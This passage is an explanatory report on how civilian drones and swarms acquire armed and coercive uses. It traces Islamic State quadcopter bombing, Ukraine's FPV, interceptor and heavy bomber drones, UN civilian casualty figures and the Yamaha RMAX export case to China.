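# How civilian drones and robot swarms acquire coercive and armed uses, and what can limit it

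## What is a civilian robot swarm, and what does mission creep mean here?

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board, flown by remote control, onboard software or both. Civilians use drones to spray crops, shoot film, race and deliver parcels. A civilian robot swarm is a group of robots that do a civilian job, such as spraying, mapping or searching for survivors, and that exchange information and adjust to one another without a person steering each one. The robots may work in the air, on the ground or in water. Soldiers, armed groups, criminals and police forces have also used civilian drones for quite different purposes. Mission creep is the gradual spread of a system from its original purpose to others, through steps that each look small.

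### The parts of a small drone

Most small civilian drones are multirotors. The airframe is a light body with arms, each holding an electric motor with a propeller. According to Simnet Academy's *Multicopter drone components*, the battery is usually lithium polymer, which is light and stores a lot of energy for its size.

A multirotor climbs, turns and tilts by changing the speeds of its propellers, without a rudder or flaps. No pilot could balance four or more motors by hand, so this is done by the autopilot, the onboard computer and software that keep the drone stable and can fly it along a route. Engineers often call it the flight controller. According to course notes from George Mason University, it uses signals from the radio receiver, satellite positioning unit, battery monitor and motion sensors to regulate the motor speeds. The radio link brings the pilot's commands to the drone and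 usually carries pictures back. The payload is whatever the drone carries to do its job, such as a camera on a stabilised mount, a tank of weedkiller or a parcel.

Nothing in that list depends on the drone's purpose. A motor that lifts twenty kilograms of fertiliser can lift any other load of that weight, and an autopilot corrects for a gust in the same way over a vineyard or a trench. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, describes how widely parts and designs are shared. Drones use the same kind of battery cells as electric cars. Interceptor drones, which bring down other drones, can use the same motor design as heavy multirotors, which lift tens of kilograms. Builders can switch one frame between reconnaissance, bombing and relaying radio signals, and Tollast finds the same modular approach in a crop drone from the Chinese maker DJI, which takes different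 sensors and farm loads.

Civilian sales also keep prices down, which matters to armies short of money. DJI said in late 2024 that farmers were using 400,000 of its agricultural drones, and China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for multirotors and their components. Tollast compares two models from 2022. The Golden Eagle, an American drone that met US defence purchasing rules, cost $14,800 with its controller. A DJI Mavic 3T, whose thermal camera had the same resolution but lower sensitivity, cost around $5,000.

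The US communications regulator's notice *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (FCC, 2025) lists a drone's critical components, including communications systems, flight controllers, ground control stations, navigation systems, batteries and motors. The notice quotes a government finding that drones are "inherently dual-use". That finding supported a decision to keep new foreign-made models off the American market, so it is not a neutral source, but the component list is hard to dispute. A wedding photographer's drone kit contains nearly everything on it. Armies also want some things that photographers rarely need, above all a way to keep flying when an enemy jams the radio link.

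### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Suppose ten drones are spraying a field, each covering its own strip, and one comes down halfway through with a dead motor.

Suppose ten drones are spraying a field and one fails halfway through its strip. If each drone is following a route loaded that morning, the other nine finish their strips and fly home, and half a strip stays unsprayed until the farmer notices. These are massed drones, meaning many drones flying at once, each with its own pilot or fixed route, without coordination among them. In a better-equipped fleet, a computer at the edge of the field tracks all ten, detects that one has stopped reporting, and sends the others new routes to cover the gap. The whole field gets sprayed, but only if the computer and its radio links keep working. In a swarm, the drones share their positions and progress with one another. When the failed drone's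 messages stop, its two neighbours divide the rest of its strip and pass some of their own work to the drones farther out, so all nine finish at about the same time without a person or central computer redrawing the plan.

Engineers have designed both kinds of repair for fixed-wing drones that circle above an area to keep it covered. *Coordinated Coverage and Fault Tolerance using Fixed-wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Shriwastav and Song, 2020) uses a "super-agent", a drone with a stronger radio that flies above the others. After several drones fail at once, the super-agent collects information about the remaining drones, calculates a new set of circles that closes the gaps, and sends each one its destination. The algorithm in *Heterogeneous Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles for Resilient Coverage of an Area* (2020) handles failures locally instead. A drone whose neighbours have failed can climb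 to a higher circle and cover a larger square that includes theirs.

Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, defines a swarm as drones that autonomously change their behaviour based on communication with one another, and calls a swarm self-healing if it adjusts to the loss of members. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, emphasises decentralisation, in which each drone follows fairly simple local rules and complex group behaviour results.

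Writers disagree about how much central direction a swarm may have. An article in War on the Rocks rules out any reliance on a central controller, a leader drone or even an internet connection. Roboticists have mostly drawn a similar line, separating centrally planned fleets, such as hundreds of warehouse robots routed by a single planner, from swarms that depend on local sensing and contact between peers. Central plans are more efficient and easier to verify, but they break down when communication does. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) argues that the division has become artificial and proposes fleets that follow a central plan in good conditions and fall back on swarming in bad ones.

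Zhou and Hunt's rule for switching between central control and swarming compares the burden of each, separately for each robot or region. The burden of central control is the effort of carrying out the plan, plus a weighted penalty for local trouble such as a crowded radio channel, a suspected cyber-attack or the loss of the operator. The burden of swarming is the inefficiency of local rules, plus the later work of fitting the robots back into a common plan. The robots start swarming when central control becomes the greater burden, with a margin in each direction so that they do not flip back and forth. In the field of sprayers, the three drones behind a hill might swarm while the other seven stay on the central plan. If Zhou and Hunt are right, nobody can sort fleets neatly into swarms and non-swarms at the point of sale, because a centrally controlled fleet may also be able to swarm.

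Drone light shows are usually not swarms, though they look like them. Skybrush, which makes software for these shows, explains that each drone flies its own pre-programmed path and does not communicate with the others. The drones keep time using clock signals from navigation satellites, and the designers rule out collisions on a computer beforehand. If the drones receive a faulty plan, they cannot correct it among themselves.

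A show in Orlando, Florida, went wrong in roughly this way in December 2024. The operators launched 500 drones without sending them the file with the final flight paths, and the whole layout was misaligned by 7 degrees. Drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a child. The pilot judged it safest to let the remaining drones finish the show. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, still calls the fleet a "swarm".

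Some drone displays may count as swarms. Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?* describes drones that share data with their neighbours to form a shape. Kallenborn cites the thousand-drone display at the 2018 Olympics as an example of swarm behaviour, but it meets Kallenborn's definition only if those drones communicated.

Writing about war uses the word "swarm" just as loosely. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes an expert who called one attack "a mass coordinated attack, not a 'swarm'", and explains that a single application can command many drones that don't coordinate with each other. CEPA's *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst* makes the same objection to calling Russia's "mobs" of drones swarms. The Bulletin article's claim that no true swarm has reached the battlefield is now out of date. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high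 autonomy drones* describes squads in which a person sets the target and the drones then decide among themselves which one attacks first.

Definitions of "swarm" differ partly because people use the word for different purposes. Haider and Schmidt (2022), in *Defining the Swarm*, written at a NATO-linked centre for air power, found no agreed definition in the alliance. Developers care about how autonomous the drones are, while defenders care about how many are coming and how they behave. Defenders also cannot tell from the ground whether the drones are coordinated by shared software or by a group of pilots. Haider and Schmidt therefore advise treating drones that seem to operate together as a swarm unless proven otherwise. That is sensible for air defence but much less useful for limiting the technology, since a rule about swarm software would not cover fifty drones flown by fifty pilots.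 Export-control law has its own definition.

### Dual-use, armed and coercive

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term dual-use to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s to make the point that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms control specialists now apply the term to anything with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates it often means a technology with a good or harmless main purpose and a harmful second use that its developers did not intend. Drones are dual-use in both senses.

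Righetti and Boulanin say that military use is not necessarily misuse, though the two are easy to confuse. A conversion is a change to a civilian drone, or to its parts or software, for an armed or coercive purpose. Ukrainians have made a great many conversions to defend their country against Russia's invasion, while a terrorist group that uses the same model to attack a crowded market commits a crime. Since the hardware can be identical, any judgement has to depend on who is attacking whom, and with what justification.

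A drone is armed if it carries a weapon or if its operator means to use it as one by crashing it into a target. A use is coercive if it forces or intimidates people, with or without a weapon. A police drone that hovers over a crowd and orders people home through a loudspeaker is coercive and unarmed. A cargo drone that takes bandages to soldiers is military, but neither armed nor coercive.

Drones that carry only cameras are harder to classify. Tollast reports that by the summer of 2022 Russians were praising small drones for making artillery faster and more accurate. A drone that finds the target takes part in the attack even if it is unarmed, so counting only armed drones misses much of what civilian models do in war.

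### Mission creep and its three routes

Legal scholars more often use the term "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in the proper work of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The definition assumes that the system already had an accepted job. The change must be one of kind rather than degree, and people must fail to notice that it is one of kind. It is contestable because people have not yet debated it. For Koops, the word "creep" is a criticism that people use to call for that debate.

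A police force might buy a drone to photograph road accidents. Officers might later use it to search for missing hikers, then to watch a football crowd, then to follow a demonstration, and then, after fitting a loudspeaker, to order the demonstrators to leave. The drone hardly changes and each use resembles the last, but dispersing a protest calls for different permission from photographing a wrecked car.

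The concept does not fit drones perfectly, because Koops wrote about systems that process data, and a drone can also hit someone. A soldier who arms a hobby drone knows that its purpose has changed, so that single act is not creep in Koops's sense. The gradual change happens through a series of small extensions before and after it.

Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that mission creep is normal, because developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. In this view, calling each new use an aberration wrongly implies that someone had control over the technology. Kornweitz also argues that a new function can do harm before anyone uses it. The World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data and defence company. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would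 suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to that data, but the possibility was enough to endanger the workers. A drone overhead can similarly intimidate the people below, because they cannot see what it carries or who is watching.

Kornweitz's main point holds up well for multirotors, which sell partly because they can carry many different loads. It suggests that a limit is weak if it rests only on the maker's original intent, but it does not show that limits can't work.

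Civilian drones and swarms reach armed or coercive uses by three routes, and a different actor takes the decision in each.

Users can convert a civilian product to armed use without the original developers' agreement or even their knowledge. Righetti and Boulanin note that the Islamic State and other armed groups have misused shop-bought drones and open-source software for almost a decade, and that Ukrainian manufacturers now build attack drones around Betaflight, an open-source autopilot program.

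A company that makes a good crop drone, or good software for coordinating several drones, may start selling to the military when it finds that a defence ministry will pay for its own version. Some developers aim at both civilian and military customers from the start. STEADFAST, the Dutch research project behind Longo's study, develops teams of people and drone swarms for both military operations and first responders. Others refuse to allow armed uses. The robot maker Boston Dynamics, for example, prohibits buyers from weaponising its general-purpose machines.

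Mission creep here means that an institution widens what it does with a tool it already has. Longo describes how a system for mapping floods could later support border surveillance, and warns that one built to sort casualties should not quietly become a surveillance or targeting system. Coercive technology can also pass from armed forces, which try it out in exceptional conditions abroad, to police at home. Longo treats these as risks to guard against and does not predict that they will occur.

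Which limits work depends on how a civilian drone acquires a coercive or armed use. A software lock may stop a user, but it does not restrict the company that wrote it. An export licence requirement can cover that company's sale to a foreign army. If a police department starts flying a rescue drone it bought last year over demonstrations, there is no new purchase or export to regulate, so only rules on the department itself will apply.

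## How did hobby drones become weapons?

The two best-documented cases are the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, and Ukraine, which has been fighting Russian forces since that year. Both began by watching the enemy with drones bought from ordinary shops, and later fitted them with explosives. The Islamic State's drone attacks dwindled within a year of its first drone killing, whereas Ukraine now makes millions of drones a year.

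### The Islamic State's quadcopters

In October 2016, two Kurdish soldiers were examining a small drone when a bomb hidden inside it exploded and killed them. According to Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, this was the first time the Islamic State killed anyone with a bomb-carrying drone, though the device worked more like a booby trap than an air attack. In January 2017, the group released a video of almost a dozen attacks in which quadcopters (four-propeller drones) dropped small munitions on its enemies. Rassler found the accuracy surprising but warns that the group's propagandists had edited the footage carefully, presumably leaving out the misses.

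The group had been preparing for this seemingly sudden campaign for at least a year. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published 21 internal documents on the drone programme found in Mosul, the group's main city in Iraq. They include forms that fighters filled in during 2015, with checks to make before and after each flight and boxes for the type of mission, including "explosive plane" and "bombing". Fighters also used drones to scout, film propaganda, correct mortar fire and guide suicide drivers through the streets.

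The attacks peaked in the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, at between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who then commanded US special operations forces, recalled a day early that year when 70 drones flew, 12 of them overhead at once, and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Although massed, the drones were not a swarm. The American-led coalition controlled the sky above them, but the troops could only shoot back with small arms.

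Estimates of the harm are hard to reconcile. Military officials believed the bombs had killed more than a dozen people, and Rassler adds that they injured dozens more. But a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day. If that rate lasted even two weeks, "dozens" is much too low. The drones frightened more people than they injured, and one resident described checking the sky every second after leaving the house.

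Rassler found that the group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The total combines two sets of purchases, which probably had different purposes. Between October 2014 and August 2015, a network run by two Bangladeshi brothers used front companies in Britain to buy from nine firms in the United States and Canada. Rassler believes those goods were for a project to counter the sophisticated drones that the United States and others were flying over the group. The other seven companies sold quadcopters. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, traced nine drones recovered in the field to sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. Nine drones are a tiny sample of a fleet that could fly 70 in a day, so the group probably had many more suppliers.

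Most of these purchases were ordinary retail orders, and those made in North America appear to have been legal. On one day in March 2015, a buyer placed the same order twelve times with one company, for more than $16,000 worth of drone parts, all for delivery to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from a border crossing held by the Islamic State. Someone bought a drone through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated it in November, apparently in Britain, and it soon turned up in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq. Rassler asks why the sellers noticed nothing, and points to an apparent lack of rules on sending such goods to the edge of a war zone.

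Rassler also attributes much of the programme's scale to centralised manufacturing, though some of the evidence is indirect. Investigators who visited the group's factories in Mosul in late 2016 found a central authority issuing specifications, several workshops contributing to each weapon, and inspectors checking the results. But those findings concerned weapons production in general, mainly rockets and mortars. The evidence specific to drones consists of the standard forms, which came from a brigade under the group's manufacturing committee, and journalists' accounts of drone workshops large and small. Most of the drones the group built itself seem to have been fixed-wing. It bought its quadcopters ready-made and added simple parts.

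Reported sightings fell to seven in September 2017. Rassler treats this decline as part of the group's wider collapse, and the timing supports that view. The Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017, and with it the factories, stores and safe space that had let the programme grow. Its enemies were also bringing in more equipment to stop drones. Breaking up the purchasing network probably mattered less. An air strike killed one of the two brothers in December 2015, more than a year before the attacks peaked, and Spanish police arrested the other only on 22 September 2017, after the campaign had faded.

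### From camera drones to factories in Ukraine

Ukrainians also began with scouting. From 2014, self-taught soldiers and volunteers flew hobby-shop drones over eastern Ukraine to watch the enemy and correct artillery fire. By 2015, Ukrainian forces were using drones to carry and release explosives, according to *Game of drones*, a study by the Warsaw research centre OSW. The Islamic State's first drone killing came a year later.

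Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 turned this improvisation into a normal way of fighting. *Moving Targets*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, describes the shift from quadcopters that dropped grenades to racing drones that fly into their targets. These are called first-person view (FPV) drones because the pilot steers by watching the drone's camera feed through goggles or on a screen. Hobbyists developed them for racing, so they are fast, turn sharply and carry little that they don't need to fly.

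The change made price far more important. A camera quadcopter that drops something and returns can fly again the next day, so an army can afford to pay several thousand dollars for it. An FPV drone used as a weapon flies only once, so it has to be cheap, and soldiers need a steady supply of new ones.

Early in the invasion, the Ukrainian state did not provide that supply. Drone units were badly short of money, and volunteers raised funds from the public and assembled drones in home workshops. Production was spread over so many places that Russia could not easily bomb it, and the builders could tailor drones to the unit that would fly them. But the drones varied in quality and operating procedures, and OSW counts more than 250 models in service with Ukraine's drone forces alone. In December 2024 the government began to require certificates for each model, which raised standards but also slowed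 deliveries and gave officials new opportunities for corruption.

Companies formed alongside the volunteers. OSW counts 41 new aircraft firms in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, with drones accounting for almost all of the growth, and another 107 in the first four months of 2025. It estimates that Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024 and expected the 2025 total to exceed 4.5 million, including more than 2 million FPV drones. Sources disagree about what the 4.5 million figure covers, as Ukraine's defence ministry had earlier announced a plan to buy that many FPV drones alone. Most drone purchases are classified, so outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement from published contracts.

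In 2024 Ukraine's government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones worth a total of 114 billion hryvnias, or roughly $1,700 each at about 42 hryvnias to the dollar. That average includes larger and more expensive models, so a basic FPV drone costs less, and press reports have usually put it at several hundred dollars. For 2025 Ukraine set aside 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, for domestically made drones, and added about $5 billion in July.

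OSW, relying on press reports from 2025, attributes to drones 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties, killed and wounded combined, and nearly 85 per cent of the military targets destroyed at the front. These shares are rough, because soldiers may hit the same vehicle with a mine, a shell and several drones, and since the drones film the result, they may be credited with damage that another weapon began. Even so, the error would have to be very large for drones to have played only a minor role.

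OSW estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, because of armour and because Russian units jam the radio link. Ukraine therefore uses an average of two and a half to five FPV drones for each target it destroys. Even at $1,700 each, which is too high for this type, those drones cost about $4,300 to $8,500, a small fraction of the price of an armoured vehicle. Jamming has pushed both armies towards drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and towards terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a chosen target.

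Much of this firepower serves defence. Ukraine uses drones to make up for having fewer soldiers and less artillery than Russia. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of soldiers in trenches. Drones, including converted crop sprayers, also carry ammunition and supplies to troops whom vehicles cannot reach safely. OSW expects drones to complement conventional weapons and doubts that they will ever replace them.

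### Racing drones as interceptors

The same designs now protect Ukrainian troops and cities from other drones. Russia uses fixed-wing scouting drones to find targets for its artillery and long-range Iranian Shahed-type drones to attack cities and power stations. Air-defence missiles can shoot down both, but Ukraine has never had enough missiles, and many cost more than the drone they destroy.

In 2024 Ukrainian crews began using FPV drones to chase the scouting drones and ram them or explode beside them. Racing drones suited the work because they climb and turn quickly and the pilot can see the target through the camera. Shahed-type drones fly at around 180 kilometres an hour, too fast for many ordinary FPV drones to catch, so Ukrainian builders made interceptor drones that keep the four rotors and the pilot's camera view but have a more streamlined body and stronger motors. The best known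 is the Sting, made by Wild Hornets, which began as a volunteer group.

In 2025, press reports put the price of a Sting at a little over $2,000. A missile for the most modern American Patriot launchers cost about $4 million, as much as well over a thousand Stings. Most estimates for a Shahed-type drone fell between $20,000 and $50,000, so a defender could lose several Stings trying to stop each one and still spend less than the attacker.

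The comparison makes the interceptor drone look somewhat better than it is. Its price leaves out the radar that finds the target and the crew that has to be in the right place, often at night. A Sting also cannot stop a ballistic missile, which is what Ukraine most needs Patriots for. Interceptor drones let Ukraine save Patriot missiles for the threats that nothing else can stop. Even so, long-range missiles and drones together caused 55 per cent of the civilian casualties that the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded in October 2026 (*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, 2026).

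### Civilians hit by short-range drones

An FPV pilot sees the target until the moment of impact. In principle this should protect civilians, because the pilot can recognise a cyclist or an ambulance and turn away. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the monitoring mission, examines whether it did so in attacks between February 2022 and April 2025. Mission staff verified 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones, including 395 deaths. They visited front-line towns, interviewed survivors and medical workers, and reviewed more than 100 videos that pro-Russian channels had posted.

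Russian attacks on territory under Ukrainian control caused 89 per cent of the casualties, and more than half of all casualties were in the Kherson region, where a river separates the two armies. The mission documented at least 237 attacks that killed or injured people in civilian cars and buses, and at least 29 attacks on ambulances and emergency crews. In some of the Russian footage, the pilots seemed to target the first moving vehicle they saw. A 68-year-old man told the monitors that he got out of his car, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, and that the operator then dropped a munition on him.

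The monitors concluded that drone operators had violated two basic duties under the law of war, to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions before attacking. They found some Russian attacks, including in Kherson, "consistent with a policy of systematic targeting" of anyone moving in a given area, and said that some incidents may be war crimes. They also doubted that pilots were checking their targets, partly because about two-thirds of the victims were men, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region. Operators may have assumed that any man was a soldier. But men may also have been more likely to be outdoors near the front, so this evidence is weaker than the footage.

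Casualties from short-range drones have risen sharply since that bulletin. They more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to a press release from the United Nations in Ukraine. In the first half of 2026 they were about 65 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025, according to UN figures in The Star's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). The monthly total for July 2026 was the highest up to then, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

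| Period | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | United Nations in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | United Nations in Ukraine |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | The Star |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | Frontliner |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine |

October's total was little more than half of July's, but close to the monthly average for the first half of the year. Casualties in Kherson region fell that month, and the mission thinks a temporary local ceasefire may have contributed.

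All these numbers are minimums, because the mission counts only the cases it can verify. The undercount is largest where its staff cannot go. In October 2026 it verified 12 deaths from all weapons in Russian-occupied territory, while Russian authorities publicly reported a total of at least 90 there and at least 59 in Russia. The mission could not check most of those claims. Nobody had published footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied areas, so the mission could not study how Ukrainian pilots chose their targets, as it could for Russian pilots. It did verify 343 civilian casualties from short-range drones in occupied territory up to April 2025, including people in buses and ambulances.

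A second difficulty is deciding who is a civilian. The Centre for Information Resilience, which helped the mission locate footage, describes its method in *The red zone map documenting Russian drone attacks in Kherson*. Its analysts look for civilian clothes and the absence of weapons or protective gear, but they acknowledge that pictures cannot entirely rule out a military link. The UN monitors saw soldiers on both sides using civilian cars, which endangers everyone else on the road. That does not excuse the pilots, who must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt.

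Casualty totals also leave out how the threat of attack affects people who have not been hit. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes a zone reaching 15 to 20 kilometres from the front in which drones endanger anyone who moves. *Deadly Drones* reports that bread lorries had stopped going to certain villages, some bus services had ended and ambulance crews could not reach patients. In a later statement, the United Nations in Ukraine reported that people near the front said they felt hunted while shopping or walking their dogs.

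No comparable official count exists outside Ukraine. Faine Greenwood, who writes on drones and humanitarian work, has started to fill the gap with *Targeted Small Drone Attacks on Civilians*, an open database and map of cases worldwide, collected from news reports, videos and social media. It separates confirmed small drones from possible ones and marks attacks on aid and health workers. It also includes some attacks by large military drones, which readers interested in hobby designs have to filter out. Greenwood warns on the site that the collection is incomplete and that not all of the incidents have been fully validated.

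The database is good evidence that such attacks happen in many places, but a poor guide to how often they happen in each. An attack near a front line full of phones and messaging channels is much more likely to be recorded than one in a region without internet access, and attackers publish the footage that suits them. A rise in entries may also reflect more people looking for attacks. Still, *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026), by the database's creator, gives an impression of the trend that matches the UN's verified figures for Ukraine. It dates the steep rise to early 2024, and UN monitors saw casualties double that July.

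### Which features mattered most

Hobby drones combined low prices, ready supply, ease of use and open software, so two cases are not enough to separate the effects of these features cleanly. The cases do suggest that different features mattered at different stages.

Ease of use mattered most at the start. A camera quadcopter's autopilot keeps it steady, so fighters with modest training could use it to scout and, later, to drop things. FPV drones are much harder to fly, and pilots usually need weeks of practice, but Ukraine and Russia still adopted them by the million. Once an army has seen what drones can do, it will train people to fly a difficult one if it is cheap and fast enough.

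Because drones were cheap, both the Islamic State and forces in Ukraine could attack often and accept failure. Documents from Mosul showed the Islamic State spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment while its enemies were spending millions to defend themselves. In Ukraine, low prices made it reasonable to lose several drones for each target destroyed.

Supply was the main reason the Islamic State's drone use remained a short campaign while Ukraine's became an industry. The Islamic State could buy enough quadcopters through ordinary retailers to frighten a city and slow an army, and losing one buyer did not stop it. But it depended on smuggled goods and on workshops in territory that it then lost. Ukraine had a state budget, legal imports and hundreds of firms. In 2024 it imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China, as well as motors, batteries and cameras for its own production.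 China made 98 per cent of the drones Ukraine imported in the lightest class. This supply still did not meet demand. OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and could use about 2,500.

Open software seems to have played little part in the Islamic State's bombing campaign, which relied mainly on ready-made quadcopters running their manufacturers' own software. It was more useful to Ukrainian builders, who could start from Betaflight. Shared knowledge may have mattered as much as the code. Greenwood describes four years in which Russian and Ukrainian fighters and tinkerers publicly posted videos, technical advice and software, while experienced operators began to advise forces abroad. Matthew Petti reports in Reason in October 2026 that Hezbollah in Lebanon and militias on both sides of Yemen's civil war have cheap attack drones. Those groups did not have to repeat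 the years of trial and error that began over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

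## How have farm and delivery drones been put to military use?

Crop-spraying drones have to lift heavy loads, fly low and steady, and follow a planned route across a field, and armies want aircraft that can do the same. Japanese officials were worrying about the military use of crop sprayers more than ten years before the Islamic State's quadcopters appeared over Mosul, and a company best known for motorcycles got into trouble over the issue.

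### Yamaha's helicopters in China

Yamaha Motor makes the RMAX, a remote-controlled helicopter for spraying crops. Between 2001 and 2005, Yamaha exported nine to Beijing BVE Technology, a Chinese aerial photography company. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *International Export Control Observer* (2007) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing largely on Japanese press reports.

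Police in Fukuoka came across the case while investigating a Tokyo company suspected of illegally employing Chinese nationals. Some of the papers they seized pointed to Yamaha's exports, and the trade ministry obtained those papers in August 2005. On 21 December Yamaha tried to send another RMAX to China, but customs officers in Nagoya noticed flaws in the paperwork and stopped the shipment. Ministry inspectors visited Yamaha's headquarters over the next two days, and police raided them on 23 January 2006.

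Yamaha denied breaking the law. According to VOA's *Japanese Police Raid Yamaha Over Helicopter Sales to China*, a director told reporters that the company was surprised and that the trade ministry had never indicated the helicopters could not go to China. Yamaha also argued that the RMAX was technically unsuited to military use and so needed no licence. The government replied that the helicopter had satellite positioning, could fly a programmed route and carried tanks that could hold chemical or biological agents. Japan had tightened its export rule on large sprayers a year before the raid, so at least some of the nine helicopters had left under looser rules.

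According to Japanese newspapers, investigators had correspondence from December 2003 in which the buyers said the helicopters were for China's military. They also had company records from 2004 describing meetings at which BVE told Yamaha executives that the army thought highly of the RMAX and hoped to buy about 100 more. The newspapers also reported that members of the army had attended negotiations in China. The case ended in a summary procedure, so no full trial tested these claims.

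Police arrested three senior Yamaha employees in February 2007. The three admitted guilt, but prosecutors judged that they could not prove an intentional violation, released them in March and charged the company instead. A court fined Yamaha ¥1 million, then about $8,500, for the one shipment that customs had stopped. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies found the sentence surprisingly light for such a large investigation. The damage to Yamaha's reputation probably harmed it more than the fine. Within six months of the raid, Yamaha had set up a special committee, an internal review and a new export-control group, according to FlightGlobal (2007).

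The investigators found a picture of an RMAX flying at a Chinese army site, but none of the reported evidence shows that the army armed the helicopters. The army may have wanted the RMAX for surveillance, since the buyer dealt in aerial photography and the helicopter carried a camera.

### Are Ukraine's night bombers really crop sprayers?

Russian soldiers call Ukraine's heavy bomber drones "Baba Yaga", after a witch in Slavic folklore. The name covers heavy multirotors from different manufacturers. They usually attack at night because they are large and fly low, and by day a machine gun can damage them.

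Many writers trace these bombers to agriculture. CEPA, for example, describes them as adapted from machines for spreading fertiliser, which is true of some early ones. In Ukrainska Pravda's *"Baba Yaga" is on fire!*, a member of the team behind the Nemesis bomber recalls that using farm drones against the advancing Russians in 2022 "seemed obvious". Those first machines could fly only three to five kilometres before the pilot lost the radio link. Mezha's *All about our drone bombers that scare the Russians* dates the converted sprayers to 2022 and adds that the technology has changed dramatically since.

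The Vampire, the best known of today's bombers, probably did not begin as a farm drone. Its engineers told Ukrainska Pravda that they started in the spring of 2022 with a surveillance drone that would hover while powered through a cable. Sending enough electricity up the cable proved complicated, so they built a free-flying drone that could carry a heavy load. In *Russia Forms Units of "Agricultural Drones" to Mirror Ukrainian Tactics*, Khomenko calls the Vampire a former agricultural drone but gives no source. The engineers' account deserves some caution, because manufacturers like to present their products as inventions, but it is first-hand and specific, and is more likely to be right.

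It is harder to tell which designs were based on sprayers. Ukrainska Pravda calls farm drones the prototype of the modern bombers, and the Nemesis team considered using them before it built its own machine. The idea clearly came from farming, but it is unknown how much of the frame, motors or software did. The team's main advance, controlling the drone through a satellite link, did not come from crop spraying. The common claim that the bombers come from farm drones is therefore true of the general concept and of some bombers improvised in 2022, but it misdescribes the Vampire. Ukrainian units have ordered the Vampire in very large numbers, and a rule limited to crop sprayers would not cover it.

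The Vampire's maker, SkyFall, says it has doubled its capacity to as many as 100,000 drones a year. According to CEPA, the price has fallen from about $20,000 in 2022 to about $8,500, and Vampires have flown more than 2.5 million combat missions since the spring of 2023. The mission count is hard to reconcile with an earlier estimate by Ukrainian developers that an average bomber survives 10 or 11 flights. At that rate, 2.5 million missions would have used up well over 200,000 Vampires. SkyFall's earlier capacity of 50,000 a year would have produced at most 150,000 in three years, so either the drones now last much longer or the mission count is too high.

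Besides bombing, these drones lay mines, carry supplies to soldiers and relay radio signals for smaller drones. After the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in 2023, crews used them to drop water, food, medicine and phones to civilians cut off by the flood.

Russia has been slower to develop such drones. In April 2025 Khomenko, relying on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reported that the Russian defence ministry had announced "agricultural drone detachments" within its drone battalions. The name was partly literal, since two of the models, the Buran and the MiS-35, had reportedly begun as civilian machines, mainly for farming, before being adapted to deliver explosives. They are better examples than the Vampire of sprayers turned into bombers.

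It is unclear how quickly those detachments became real units. Litnarovych's *Russia Admits It's Falling Behind Ukraine in Heavy Combat Drones* still described the detachments as a plan in December 2025, when Vladimir Putin conceded on television that Russia was short of drones like Baba Yaga. Russian announcements are also hard to reconcile. TASS's *Russia's bomber drone Koshchei begins to be used in special operation zone* (2025) had the new heavy bomber flying missions in September, but CEPA reports that the defence ministry announced the first ones ready for delivery only at the end of January 2026. Rozouvan's *Russia's heavy-lift UAV operators undergo training lasting up to two months* (2026) reports that by April 2026 a Russian officer was telling state media that heavy-drone units formed over the winter were in combat. The Koshchei's developer calls it an equivalent of Baba Yaga but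 "a completely different device" technically, so Russia too seems to be moving from adapted farm machines to ones built for war.

### Myanmar's resistance arms farm drones

Farm drones have mattered more in Myanmar than anywhere else. In February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government and then killed hundreds of protesters. Many young people formed armed groups and allied with ethnic armies that had been fighting the state for decades. The new groups had few rifles, little ammunition and no aircraft, while the army had jets, helicopters and artillery.

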